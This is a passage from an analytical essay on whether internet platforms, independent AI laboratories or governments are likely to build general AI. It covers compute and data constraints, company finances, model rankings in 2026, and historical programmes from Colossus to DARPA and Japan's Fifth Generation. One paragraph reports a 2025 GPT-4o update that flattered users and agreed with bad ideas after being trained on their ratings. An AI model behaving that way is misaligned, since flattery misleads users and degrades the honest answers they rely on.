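
Serving users takes up some of that compute. OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving its products in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. A commentary by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce for users is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. A company whose demand outgrows its supply must turn customers away, raise prices or take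 chips from its researchers. A secret programme with the same chips could use all of them for research.

Text could run short, because the loop brings in money for chips but doesn't make people write more. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that the best use of a fixed amount of compute was to give a model about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. With N parameters, the number of operations is then

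6 × N × 20N = 120N².

The amount of training text therefore needs to grow with the square root of compute. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would need about 2 trillion parameters and 40 trillion tokens. If compute grows fivefold a year, the text needed grows each year by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human writing at around 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for poor quality and the option of training on good text more than once. At that growth rate, the text needed would rise from 40 trillion to 300 trillion tokens in about two and a half years. Their range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens would be reached in about one to four years.

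The prediction loss of OpenAI's models has fallen faster since early 2026, which suggests that a shortage is not yet slowing progress. In November 2026 the company published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as rare confirmation from a closed lab that pretraining is still improving.

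The test sample is all code, so it is weak evidence of how well the same models predict a novel or a medical history. The losses also don't show whether OpenAI found more text, had older models write some, or learned to get more out of what it had. But the record so far doesn't fit the simplest version of the worry, that progress stops when the web runs out.

Users can also push training in the wrong direction by rewarding answers that please them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. The company withdrew it within days. It said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The loop might have kept working commercially, since people who enjoy flattery come back for more, but it would have stopped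 producing better thinking. Because OpenAI caught the problem, this looks like a recurring distortion that companies can correct if they are careful.

The most serious weakness is money, because at some companies the loop doesn't yet pay for itself. OpenAI expects about $35 billion of revenue in 2026 and expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. It therefore expects to spend roughly $2.30 for every dollar of revenue. The company forecasts that revenue will triple to about $105 billion in 2027. But *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that annualised revenue, the latest sales pace projected over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. Investors have to cover the shortfall,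 and OpenAI has had to give them extra time to join its latest funding round.

Anthropic comes much closer to covering its costs. Its operating loss for the third quarter was $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term compute. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. The commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing very quickly.

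The hyperscalers have begun to borrow heavily too. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five largest technology companies now spend more than their operations bring in. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over a year.

On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that the financing of AI has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to another. The Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's amount. That is about 8% of all bond borrowing by companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).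 The Bank expects AI businesses to need still more in 2027.

In a "circular" deal, for example, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI lab. The lab pays the money to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company uses it to buy the chip maker's chips. All three can report growing business, although no outside customer has paid for anything yet. If the lab's products then sell badly, all three are in trouble at once.

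Investors have already shown that they can change their minds quickly. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in one day in October, wiping out $500 billion of value, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. One reason was slower growth in search, which investors fear AI chatbots are replacing. Chatbots may be reducing the search revenue that pays for Google's own work on AI.

The Bank's warning isn't a forecast of a crash, and a crash would hurt some companies more than others. OpenAI would struggle first, because it depends on new money every year. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before raising over $100 billion more by selling shares to the public. Google could halve its investment and still have an enormous computing budget. The chips and buildings would also remain, probably at lower prices. When money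 for internet companies became scarce around 2001, Webmind closed and Google kept growing. If investors withdrew now, general AI would probably be delayed and fewer companies would be able to build it, but the survivors could easily be internet companies.

### Would a company bother to make it general?

A company that has all the inputs might still have no reason to build a general machine. Customers pay to get particular jobs done. A bank that wants to detect stolen cards doesn't need a system that can also write poetry, and a narrow system is usually faster and cheaper to run. For years the internet companies focused on narrow systems. Their most profitable AI picked advertisements, ranked search results and recommended films, although Larry Page talked about general intelligence in interviews.

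The reply is that one general model can serve many products for less than it costs to build a narrow model for each. Suppose that a general model costs $1 billion to train and $1 million to adapt to each product, while a narrow model costs $20 million per product. For k products, in millions of dollars, the general route is cheaper when

1,000 + k < 20k,

which is true from the 53rd product onwards. A company with three products should build three narrow models, but one with hundreds of products, or with a service that lets strangers invent their own, should train the general model. This favours the largest internet companies and the labs that sell to everybody.

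Running costs can reverse the result. A spam filter might check 100 billion messages a year. If a general model cost a tenth of a cent more per message, it would add $100 million a year, far more than the $19 million saved by not building a narrow filter. So the objection holds for simple tasks done in enormous numbers. The reply is strongest for the many different jobs that nobody does often enough to justify a dedicated model, such as translating a village's planning rules or repairing a twenty-year-old payroll program.

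Since 2022 the evidence has mostly favoured the reply. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token to use its models, with a smaller part from subscriptions. These customers can use the same model for whatever they like, so Anthropic earns money from uses it never had to plan. On Pachocki's account, this works partly because developers get many specialised abilities by building on a broad predictor, so the general model is often the cheapest starting point even for a narrow product.

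Token sales don't show how varied the work is, however. If most of the tokens were used for programming, companies would be earning money from something broader than a spam filter but much narrower than a general intelligence. Customers can also work around a weakness by giving that part of the job to a person. A model that is excellent at law but very bad at remembering last month's meeting can still earn billions, although it would fail the Google DeepMind standard that allows no serious weakness in any faculty. Commercial pressure will lead companies to fix the weaknesses that reduce sales. They will fix the others only if someone at the company wants general intelligence for its own sake or expects it to be profitable later.

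## Do the big platforms lead, or the laboratories they finance?

In 2017 Google had more text, computers, users and money than almost any other organisation interested in AGI. It also employed the people who invented the network design that nearly all language models now use. Yet OpenAI, a laboratory that had no products in 2017, was the first to turn the design into something hundreds of millions of people wanted. A forecast that AGI will come from the internet industry therefore leaves open whether a platform company or a smaller laboratory will build it.

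### From the transformer to ChatGPT

In June 2017 eight researchers working at Google published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer. Earlier language networks mostly read one word at a time and kept a running summary, which tended to lose details from the start of a long passage. A transformer goes back to the words themselves and calculates which ones matter.

Take the unfinished sentence "The cat ignored the milk because it had gone". To predict "sour", the model needs "milk" much more than "cat". It gives each word a relevance score, which it has learned to do in training, and turns the scores into weights:

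weight of a word = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all the words.

If "milk" scores 3, "cat" scores 1 and the other words score too low to matter, "milk" gets 88% of the weight and "cat" 12%. The model then mixes information from the words in those proportions. Large models repeat this step in dozens of layers.

The older networks had to finish one word before starting the next. A transformer can process every word of a passage at once during training, so developers can spread the work over thousands of chips, which made very large models practical.

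Google's researchers used the design for translation, and the company later used it in search. OpenAI used it to predict text and kept making the model bigger. Its first GPT model, released in June 2018, had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3 had about 1,500 times as many two years later. Kahn (2020), in *Inside big tech’s quest for human-level A.I*, reported that few researchers outside the company believed size alone would lead to general intelligence. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, questioned whether OpenAI had considered diminishing returns.

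OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023 and merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind the following month.

### Why was Google late?

Google was late to release a chatbot but not to build one. It announced LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, in May 2021. In April 2022 it described PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and took about eight times as much compute to train as GPT-3. Judging by when models were built rather than released, Google had a good claim to the lead that spring. It lost that claim in August, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, which by outside estimates used roughly eight times as much compute as PaLM.

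One common explanation is that Google was protecting its search advertising. Search brought in $162 billion in 2022, 57% of Alphabet's revenue, and a chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

These facts show that Google had a motive to hold back a chatbot, but not that it held one back for that reason. Google could have sold PaLM to software developers without affecting search, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3 since 2020. Amazon and Meta didn't produce a ChatGPT either, though they had no comparable search advertising to protect. The danger to search has also been slower to arrive than this explanation implies. Google's quarterly search revenue has grown by almost half since the end of 2022.

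There is better evidence that Google feared for its reputation. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot at Google and wanted to let the public try it. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, executives refused, at least once on the grounds that it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, so this evidence can't be a product of hindsight. According to CNBC, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff in December 2022 that the company had more reputation to lose than a start-up and had to move more cautiously. Hindsight may have influenced his explanation, since caution is a flattering reason for being late.

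Google's fear of embarrassment was reasonable. Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, and took down its public demonstration after three days because it generated fluent but false statements. In February 2023 an advertisement for Google's chatbot, Bard, contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. But this fear explains only why Google didn't release its models, not why OpenAI was the company that trained GPT-4.

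Google may have suffered from dividing its researchers between two laboratories. Brain and DeepMind each built their own large language models, and Google's decision to merge them suggests that its executives thought the division was holding the company back. The laboratories can't have been short of people, though. Kahn reported that DeepMind alone had about 900 employees, and expenses of $746 million in 2018, whereas OpenAI's research staff numbered 120 in early 2020. If the division did harm, it was probably because neither laboratory could get enough of Google's chips for one very large training run.

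A fourth explanation gets less attention but covers more of the cases: large bets on a single approach are harder to make in a platform company's laboratory, which has many projects and senior people attached to each of them. OpenAI was willing to stake most of what it had on larger models when most experts thought this was a mistake. Microsoft also fits the pattern, since it had research laboratories around the world and little search advertising revenue to lose, yet ended up paying OpenAI to do the work.

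### Who pays, and who decides

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, which Kahn took as a sign that Microsoft's own AI research was falling short. OpenAI needed the money because donations couldn't cover the computing it had to rent. It agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, so part of the investment came back to Microsoft as rent. Microsoft became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology, but the deal gave it no ownership of AGI, and OpenAI's non-profit board kept voting control. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, and OpenAI had promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

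Anthropic has two such backers. Amazon committed $8 billion in 2023 and 2024 and became Anthropic's main supplier of computing. Google had invested more than $3 billion by early 2025 and owned about 14%, according to court filings that the *New York Times* reported, but it had no voting rights or board seat. Google also sells computing to Anthropic, so it profits as both a shareholder and a supplier when a direct competitor to its own models succeeds.

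Financing a laboratory does not necessarily give a platform control over it. Microsoft was by far the largest investor in OpenAI, but it had no power to stop the board from dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023, and it learned of the decision only minutes before the public. It could still influence what happened next. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, which made his return to OpenAI much more likely. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back in charge within five days.

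Its leverage has shrunk since then, because the laboratories have found other suppliers. OpenAI signed a cloud deal with Google in 2025 and another with Amazon in February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built in Memphis for its own models, and part of that centre's successor. A supplier that cut off one of these laboratories would lose a great deal of rent and, in some cases, damage its own investment in the laboratory.

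According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's bill for computing and related facilities was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, well over half its revenue in those months.

When Anthropic trains a model in an Amazon data centre, Amazon owns the machines, but Anthropic's staff build the model and its managers decide when to start and stop training. In the usual sense of "built", then, the laboratory built the model.

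### How much of the world's compute do the laboratories use?

The five hyperscalers own about 70% of the world's AI compute, but their own laboratories don't have far more of it than the laboratories that rent from them. Epoch AI estimated how much compute five leading laboratories were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving users, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Laboratory | Main suppliers of its hardware | Median estimate | 90% interval |
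|---|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Google | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceX | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, but chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and OpenAI's share was

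1.74 ÷ 16 ≈ 11%.

If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running and the share was nearly 15%. Epoch AI therefore estimates the share at 10% to 15%, and thinks all five together probably used less than half of the total. The rest went to smaller developers, people running downloadable models, and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what Instagram users see.

Google owned about 5 million of the 20 million chips, nearly three times what OpenAI rented, yet DeepMind and OpenAI had about the same amount of computing power. The intervals for the two laboratories overlap so much that either could have had more. Roughly half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind has to share the rest with advertising, recommendations and other internal uses. Unlike OpenAI, Google could take chips from its other businesses in an emergency, but it would have to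 break contracts with customers to take very many.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI offers a deliberately simple projection: suppose the pair start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share after t years is then

20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t,

which reaches about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. Well before that, they would have to slow down or persuade somebody to build far more chips and data centres.

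### The ranking in late 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, combines nine tests into an index. Office work, programming, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each count for a quarter of the score. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of it, so that a model can't do well just by having seen the answers in training.

In mid-November 2026, two independent laboratories were slightly ahead of the best platform company on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third with 61 points (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 59 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*,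 2026).

Ask users, and the order changes. On Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Google held the first three places in the week to 22 November and Meta the fourth, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Fable 5.2 was seventh, 24 points behind Carbon. On Arena's scale, a gap of 24 points means that voters would choose Carbon's answer over Fable's in

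1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−24/400)) ≈ 53%

of direct comparisons. Voters can judge whether an answer is pleasant and clear more easily than whether a physics calculation is right, so the index is the better guide to general intelligence.

In early September, large incumbents still seemed too slow to lead. Google had promised its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro for June and still hadn't released it. Its best model was tenth on the index, and Fortune (2026) reported that many people in the industry doubted it could catch up. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, asked "gemini who?" At the end of the month Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon, which equalled GPT-6 Astra's score and put the company back among the top three laboratories, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). On 28 October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google first, though only selected users could try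 the model. By 18 November Google had released four models in seven weeks.

Google had already reached the top before this. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew level with OpenAI's o3 at the frontier in June 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, 3.1 Pro, both took first place on release, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Google still has a search business to protect and a reputation to lose, so neither can permanently prevent it from leading. The division between its laboratories is the only supposed cause of its delay that it has clearly removed.

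But Google has never kept its lead for long, despite its enormous fleet, and Carbon was in first place for less than three weeks. The leaders are so close that who first crosses a particular threshold for AGI may depend on release schedules as much as on the kind of company. An independent laboratory seems a little more likely than Google to be first, mainly because two of them are near the top.

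OpenAI may not count as independent in that comparison for much longer. It was a research laboratory when it trained GPT-3, but its billion or so users now make it a platform company by any ordinary standard. If it builds the first AGI, people who predicted an internet company and people who predicted a small laboratory could both claim to have been right.

### China's contenders

China has the same two kinds of company. Alibaba is a platform company, with online shops, a large cloud business and its own Qwen models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot is a start-up founded in 2023. At the end of 2025, Caixin Global (2025) described a contest mainly among internet giants, led by Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. High costs were pushing most start-ups away from consumer products and towards work for particular industries.

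A year later, the big platforms had not pulled ahead. In the Arena ranking for late November, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 22nd and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max was 26th, only four points behind. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 29th, although it had scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, when the leader scored 58 and DeepSeek's best model scored 32.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how much earlier a closed model had first reached each downloadable model's score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier. Amazon's downloadable model, Ergo, was 177 days behind, although Amazon's computing budget must be many times Moonshot's.

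A three-month gap is small enough that one unusually good training run could put a Chinese company in the lead. But the gap may be wider than it looks. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced several of its tests with harder, mostly private ones, and the best downloadable model went from 3 points behind the leading model to 12.

The gap between the two countries is much wider in revenue. Evli, an investment company, cites Bloomberg figures that put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion in July 2026 and OpenAI's at $40 billion in August. The comparison favours Anthropic because, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Epoch AI also reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as the American pair, which would be around $10 billion a year based on the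 summer figures.

Chinese models are widely used. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-July they were the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose between models. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, and the American programming company Cursor built one of its models on Kimi. But Chinese developers charge far less, and when they publish a model's parameters, other companies can run it without paying them. Their users therefore bring in much less revenue to spend on more compute.

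Moonshot needed outside money and, like OpenAI and Anthropic, got it from a big platform company. By 2024 Alibaba had invested about $800 million in Moonshot for a stake of roughly 36%, reportedly paying part of it in cloud computing credits.

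## What is the record of government and secret programmes in computing?

A government doesn't need customers or investors, so it can pay for a machine that no company would build and then keep it hidden. Britain did this during the Second World War, when Post Office engineers built Colossus, an electronic computer for breaking German ciphers. It was working at Bletchley Park by early 1944. The US Army showed the public an electronic computer, ENIAC, two years later. For about thirty years people generally thought ENIAC was the first, because the British government said almost nothing about Colossus.

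Since then, small secret teams have made discoveries in cryptography years before anyone else. The large state programmes that set out to build intelligent machines were mostly public, and none succeeded.

### Two discoveries about codes

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, such as a long list of numbers. By the 1960s, supplying these keys had become a problem for the armed forces. James Ellis, who worked at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, thought a shared key was unavoidable until he read a Bell Telephone report from 1944. Its unnamed author suggested that a person receiving a call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear the noise, but the recipient would know exactly what had been added and could subtract it.

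In January 1970 Ellis proved that written messages could be encrypted in a similar way, with the recipient taking part. He says in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the question came to him in bed and the proof took a few minutes. But the proof relied on impossibly large tables. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. According to his Chalkdust interview, *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he did it overnight, about six weeks after joining the agency.

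Cocks used the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. Suppose the recipient chooses the primes 5 and 7 and announces their product, 35. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the power 35, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, which is 18. The recipient looks for a number that, multiplied by 35, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 and by 6 (one less than each prime). The number 11 works, and

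18¹¹ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 35.

Finding 11 in this way requires the two primes. Anyone can factorise 35, but with primes hundreds of digits long an eavesdropper is stuck.

GCHQ didn't use the method. It would have needed special hardware and still been slow on the computers of the time, and Ellis's purpose had been to save money. Researchers in the United States independently found and published the same ideas, which later became essential for online payments. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman also introduced digital signatures, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Ellis doesn't list signatures among GCHQ's discoveries. Cocks learned of the public version of his method from *Scientific American*, and GCHQ disclosed its work only in 1997.

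IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA) shared the other secret, a method of attacking ciphers now called differential cryptanalysis. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between cash machines and a central computer. IBM's cipher became the Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 1977 after technical advice from the NSA. The design included defences against the attack, which no outsider had yet described.

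Ciphers of this kind mix the key into the message with an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. An attacker arranges the encryption of two messages, a and b, that differ in a known way. Both go through the same key, k, so the key cancels out of the comparison:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

The cipher then scrambles the bits with lookup tables, but some differences come out of the tables more often than others. With enough pairs of messages, the attacker can use these tendencies to work out the key.

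IBM's team chose tables that kept the tendencies weak. No particular difference could come out of a table more than a quarter of the time, so the chance of predicting the result through n tables was at most about (1/4)ⁿ. For 19 tables, that is less than one in 200 billion. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains that the team knew of the attack by 1974 and, after discussions with the NSA, kept it secret to protect America's advantage over other countries. Don Coppersmith was one of the designers and wanted to dispel rumours of a hidden weakness, so he was not a neutral source, but later attacks by outsiders support his account. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir's best attack needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

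| Discovery | Secret record | Open publication | Lead |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Secret messages are possible without a shared key | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A practical method using prime numbers | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Two people can agree on a key in public | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | about 16 years |

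The three-month lead is misleadingly short, because Malcolm Williamson of GCHQ had the idea well before he wrote it down. Governments may also have had longer leads that they have not disclosed.

These teams needed a few good mathematicians and very little equipment. They had little competition because hardly anyone outside government worked on cryptography professionally. A secret team could probably still find an important idea about AI in this way. But GCHQ couldn't put its best idea into practice with the computers of 1973, and an idea about training general AI might be useless to a team without a large number of chips.

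### A billion dollars for machine intelligence

In October 1983 DARPA, the defence research agency, announced a plan for machines that could see, understand speech and reason. *Strategic Computing* (DARPA, 1983) put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million. It proposed building a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. A later history, also called *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), reports that DARPA had spent just over $1 billion by the time the programme ended in 1993. DARPA commissioned that history and then stopped funding it.

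Very little of this was secret. DARPA published the plan and gave most of the work to universities and companies. Some money for classified projects passed through the budget, but a former DARPA manager told the historians that about as much left the budget as entered it.

Robert Kahn, who had helped design the internet, thought of the programme as a pyramid. Better chips would allow faster computers, faster computers would run better AI software, and that software would make the military applications possible. Kahn wanted to follow the research wherever it led, but DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted particular products by particular dates, because Congress and the armed forces would pay for those. They never settled the disagreement, and both left in 1985. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme.

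DARPA's self-driving vehicle was twelve feet tall, had eight wheels and was supposed to cross the hills outside Denver by itself. Shapiro, in *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project*, recalls being asked to improve a 300-page proposal for it that left out the technical approach. DARPA eventually cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant, but the navy got two useful planning programs. A program for scheduling military transport is said to have been valuable enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything DARPA had spent on AI during the programme.

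Speech recognition went well. By 1989 a system called Sphinx could recognise a thousand words from any speaker with 94% accuracy. Computer vision did badly, and so did expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. DARPA had hoped for a general expert system that would work in many fields, but developers still had to build a new one for each job.

The programme was more successful at making computers fast. It supported machines that divided their work among many processors, and in May 1991 one from Intel set a record of 8.6 billion operations a second. But programmers found such machines very hard to use, and Thinking Machines, another company that DARPA had backed, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. By then the agency had quietly changed its goal from machine intelligence to faster computing.

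Better management wouldn't have saved the original goal. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so Intel's record-breaking machine would have needed

3 × 10²³ ÷ (8.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.5 × 10¹³ seconds,

or about 1.1 million years. A thousand of them would have needed more than a thousand years, and the web text that GPT-3 learned from hardly existed.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

DARPA got its money partly because Congress was worried about Japan. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that reasoned from stored knowledge. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project spent ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, over ten years and employed around 100 young engineers.

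The project based its machines on logic programming. In logic programming, a programmer might tell the computer that Hana is Kenji's parent, that Kenji is Yumi's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent. The computer can then work out that Hana is Yumi's grandparent without a separate procedure for finding grandparents. Many such deductions can run at the same time, so the engineers designed machines with many processors to speed up the work.

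Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project did build working machines, and Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the enormous gains from running deductions in parallel. But few people wanted to buy the hardware. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, wrote that most foreign researchers admired the project's vision but saw its inability to compete commercially as its main failure. Tick had worked at the project's institute and thought well of it, so his report of this failure is probably reliable.

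The bigger problem was supplying the knowledge. A computer can reason very fast about grandparents but can't answer questions about insulin or a custody dispute unless somebody writes down the facts and rules. Today's language models get most of their knowledge from text. Logic was a respectable choice in 1982, and others made it too, but the Japanese ministry committed a national project to it for ten years. Roland and Shiman report that America's lead over Japan in AI and software grew during that time.

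### From a commander's assistant to Siri

DARPA tried again in 2003, with a programme for software assistants that could learn. The largest part was CALO, short for "cognitive assistant that learns and organizes". SRI International, the institute that had received the first ARPANET message, led more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions over five years (SRI, *75 Years of Innovation*). The project cost taxpayers about $150 million, according to Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010).

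CALO was meant to arrange meetings, sort information, keep track of tasks and get better at all of this with use. The army added some of the programme's technology to Command Post of the Future, a system for planning operations, but CALO itself remained a prototype.

Siri came indirectly out of CALO. Holloway's *Voice Assistants (Siri)* explains that Adam Cheyer, an SRI researcher who knew the whole of CALO, also built a simpler assistant for a group of phone companies. Dag Kittlaus, a manager at Motorola, couldn't persuade his employer to use it, so he left and founded Siri with Cheyer and Tom Gruber. A 1980 law, the Bayh-Dole Act, let SRI license technology that the government had paid for. Siri released its app in February 2010, and Apple had bought the company by the end of April.

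SRI's Norman Winarsky told Xconomy that Siri had received only a small part of CALO's technology, and that the government was "almost never the right market" for such inventions. SRI earns money from spin-offs, so he had an interest in saying this, but the history is consistent with his view. The army could use a planning assistant in a few hundred command posts, whereas Apple could put one in every phone it sold.

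If Siri had been the first AGI, the military would have supplied some of its ingredients, a start-up would have built it and Apple would have controlled it. It would not have been a government AGI, although DARPA could fairly have claimed some credit.

### What the Manhattan Project had

People who expect a government to build AGI usually have the Manhattan Project in mind as a precedent. It produced an atomic bomb within about three years of the US Army taking charge in 1942, and at its peak it cost about 0.4% of American GDP a year. DARPA's programme averaged about $100 million a year when GDP was around $5 trillion, or 0.002%, so the Manhattan Project at its peak was about 200 times as large relative to the economy.

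The Manhattan Project also had advantages that money couldn't buy. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938 and published the result within weeks, so physicists knew the principle of the bomb before the project began. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the kind that a bomb needs, and separating it took enormous factories, which the government could own and guard. The war gave leading scientists a reason to leave their universities, move to a remote laboratory and stop publishing. No companies were trying to sell atomic bombs, so the army didn't have to compete with them for staff or customers.

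Even so, the Soviet Union found out about the American bomb project. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and warned Stalin. Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, passed details of its design to Soviet intelligence. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

### When can money buy speed?

A crash programme to build an atomic bomb in 1932 would almost certainly have failed, however much the government had spent, because nobody knew which problems to work on. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) uses this example to ask when AGI might become ready for such a programme. It defines a problem's "surface area" as the number of places where people can usefully work on it at once. A problem that depends on one missing idea has a small surface area, and hiring a thousand more researchers may not help.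 Once scientists have divided it into clear sub-problems, a period the paper calls the runway, extra money can speed up progress a great deal.

They suggest several signs that AI has reached this point. Researchers would have a list of the remaining sub-problems and could predict how much progress a given amount of computing or data would produce. Progress would depend more on equipment than on rare insights, several approaches would be possible at once, and experiments would give quick results. Outsiders could also watch the behaviour of well-informed companies and governments. For example, a laboratory that suddenly raised far more money would probably have found a way to use it.

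In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AI had most likely not reached the "runway", the point from which a well-funded sprint could produce general machine intelligence. One reason was that no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. By their test, that has changed. OpenAI and Anthropic now spend tens of billions, and developers can predict fairly well how a model's loss will fall as they add compute. This doesn't prove that only engineering problems remain. The companies may be mistaken, as DARPA was in 1983, and Levin and Maas accept that nine out of ten such sprints might be premature.

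Their other assumption, that a sprint costing around $80 billion a year would be effectively beyond the private sector, has held up less well. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan about nine times as much capital spending for 2026, though not all of it is for AI. The American government had no domestic competitors when it set out to build the atomic bomb, but a government that wanted to sprint towards AGI now would find several companies already trying to build it.

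### Is AI the wrong kind of technology?

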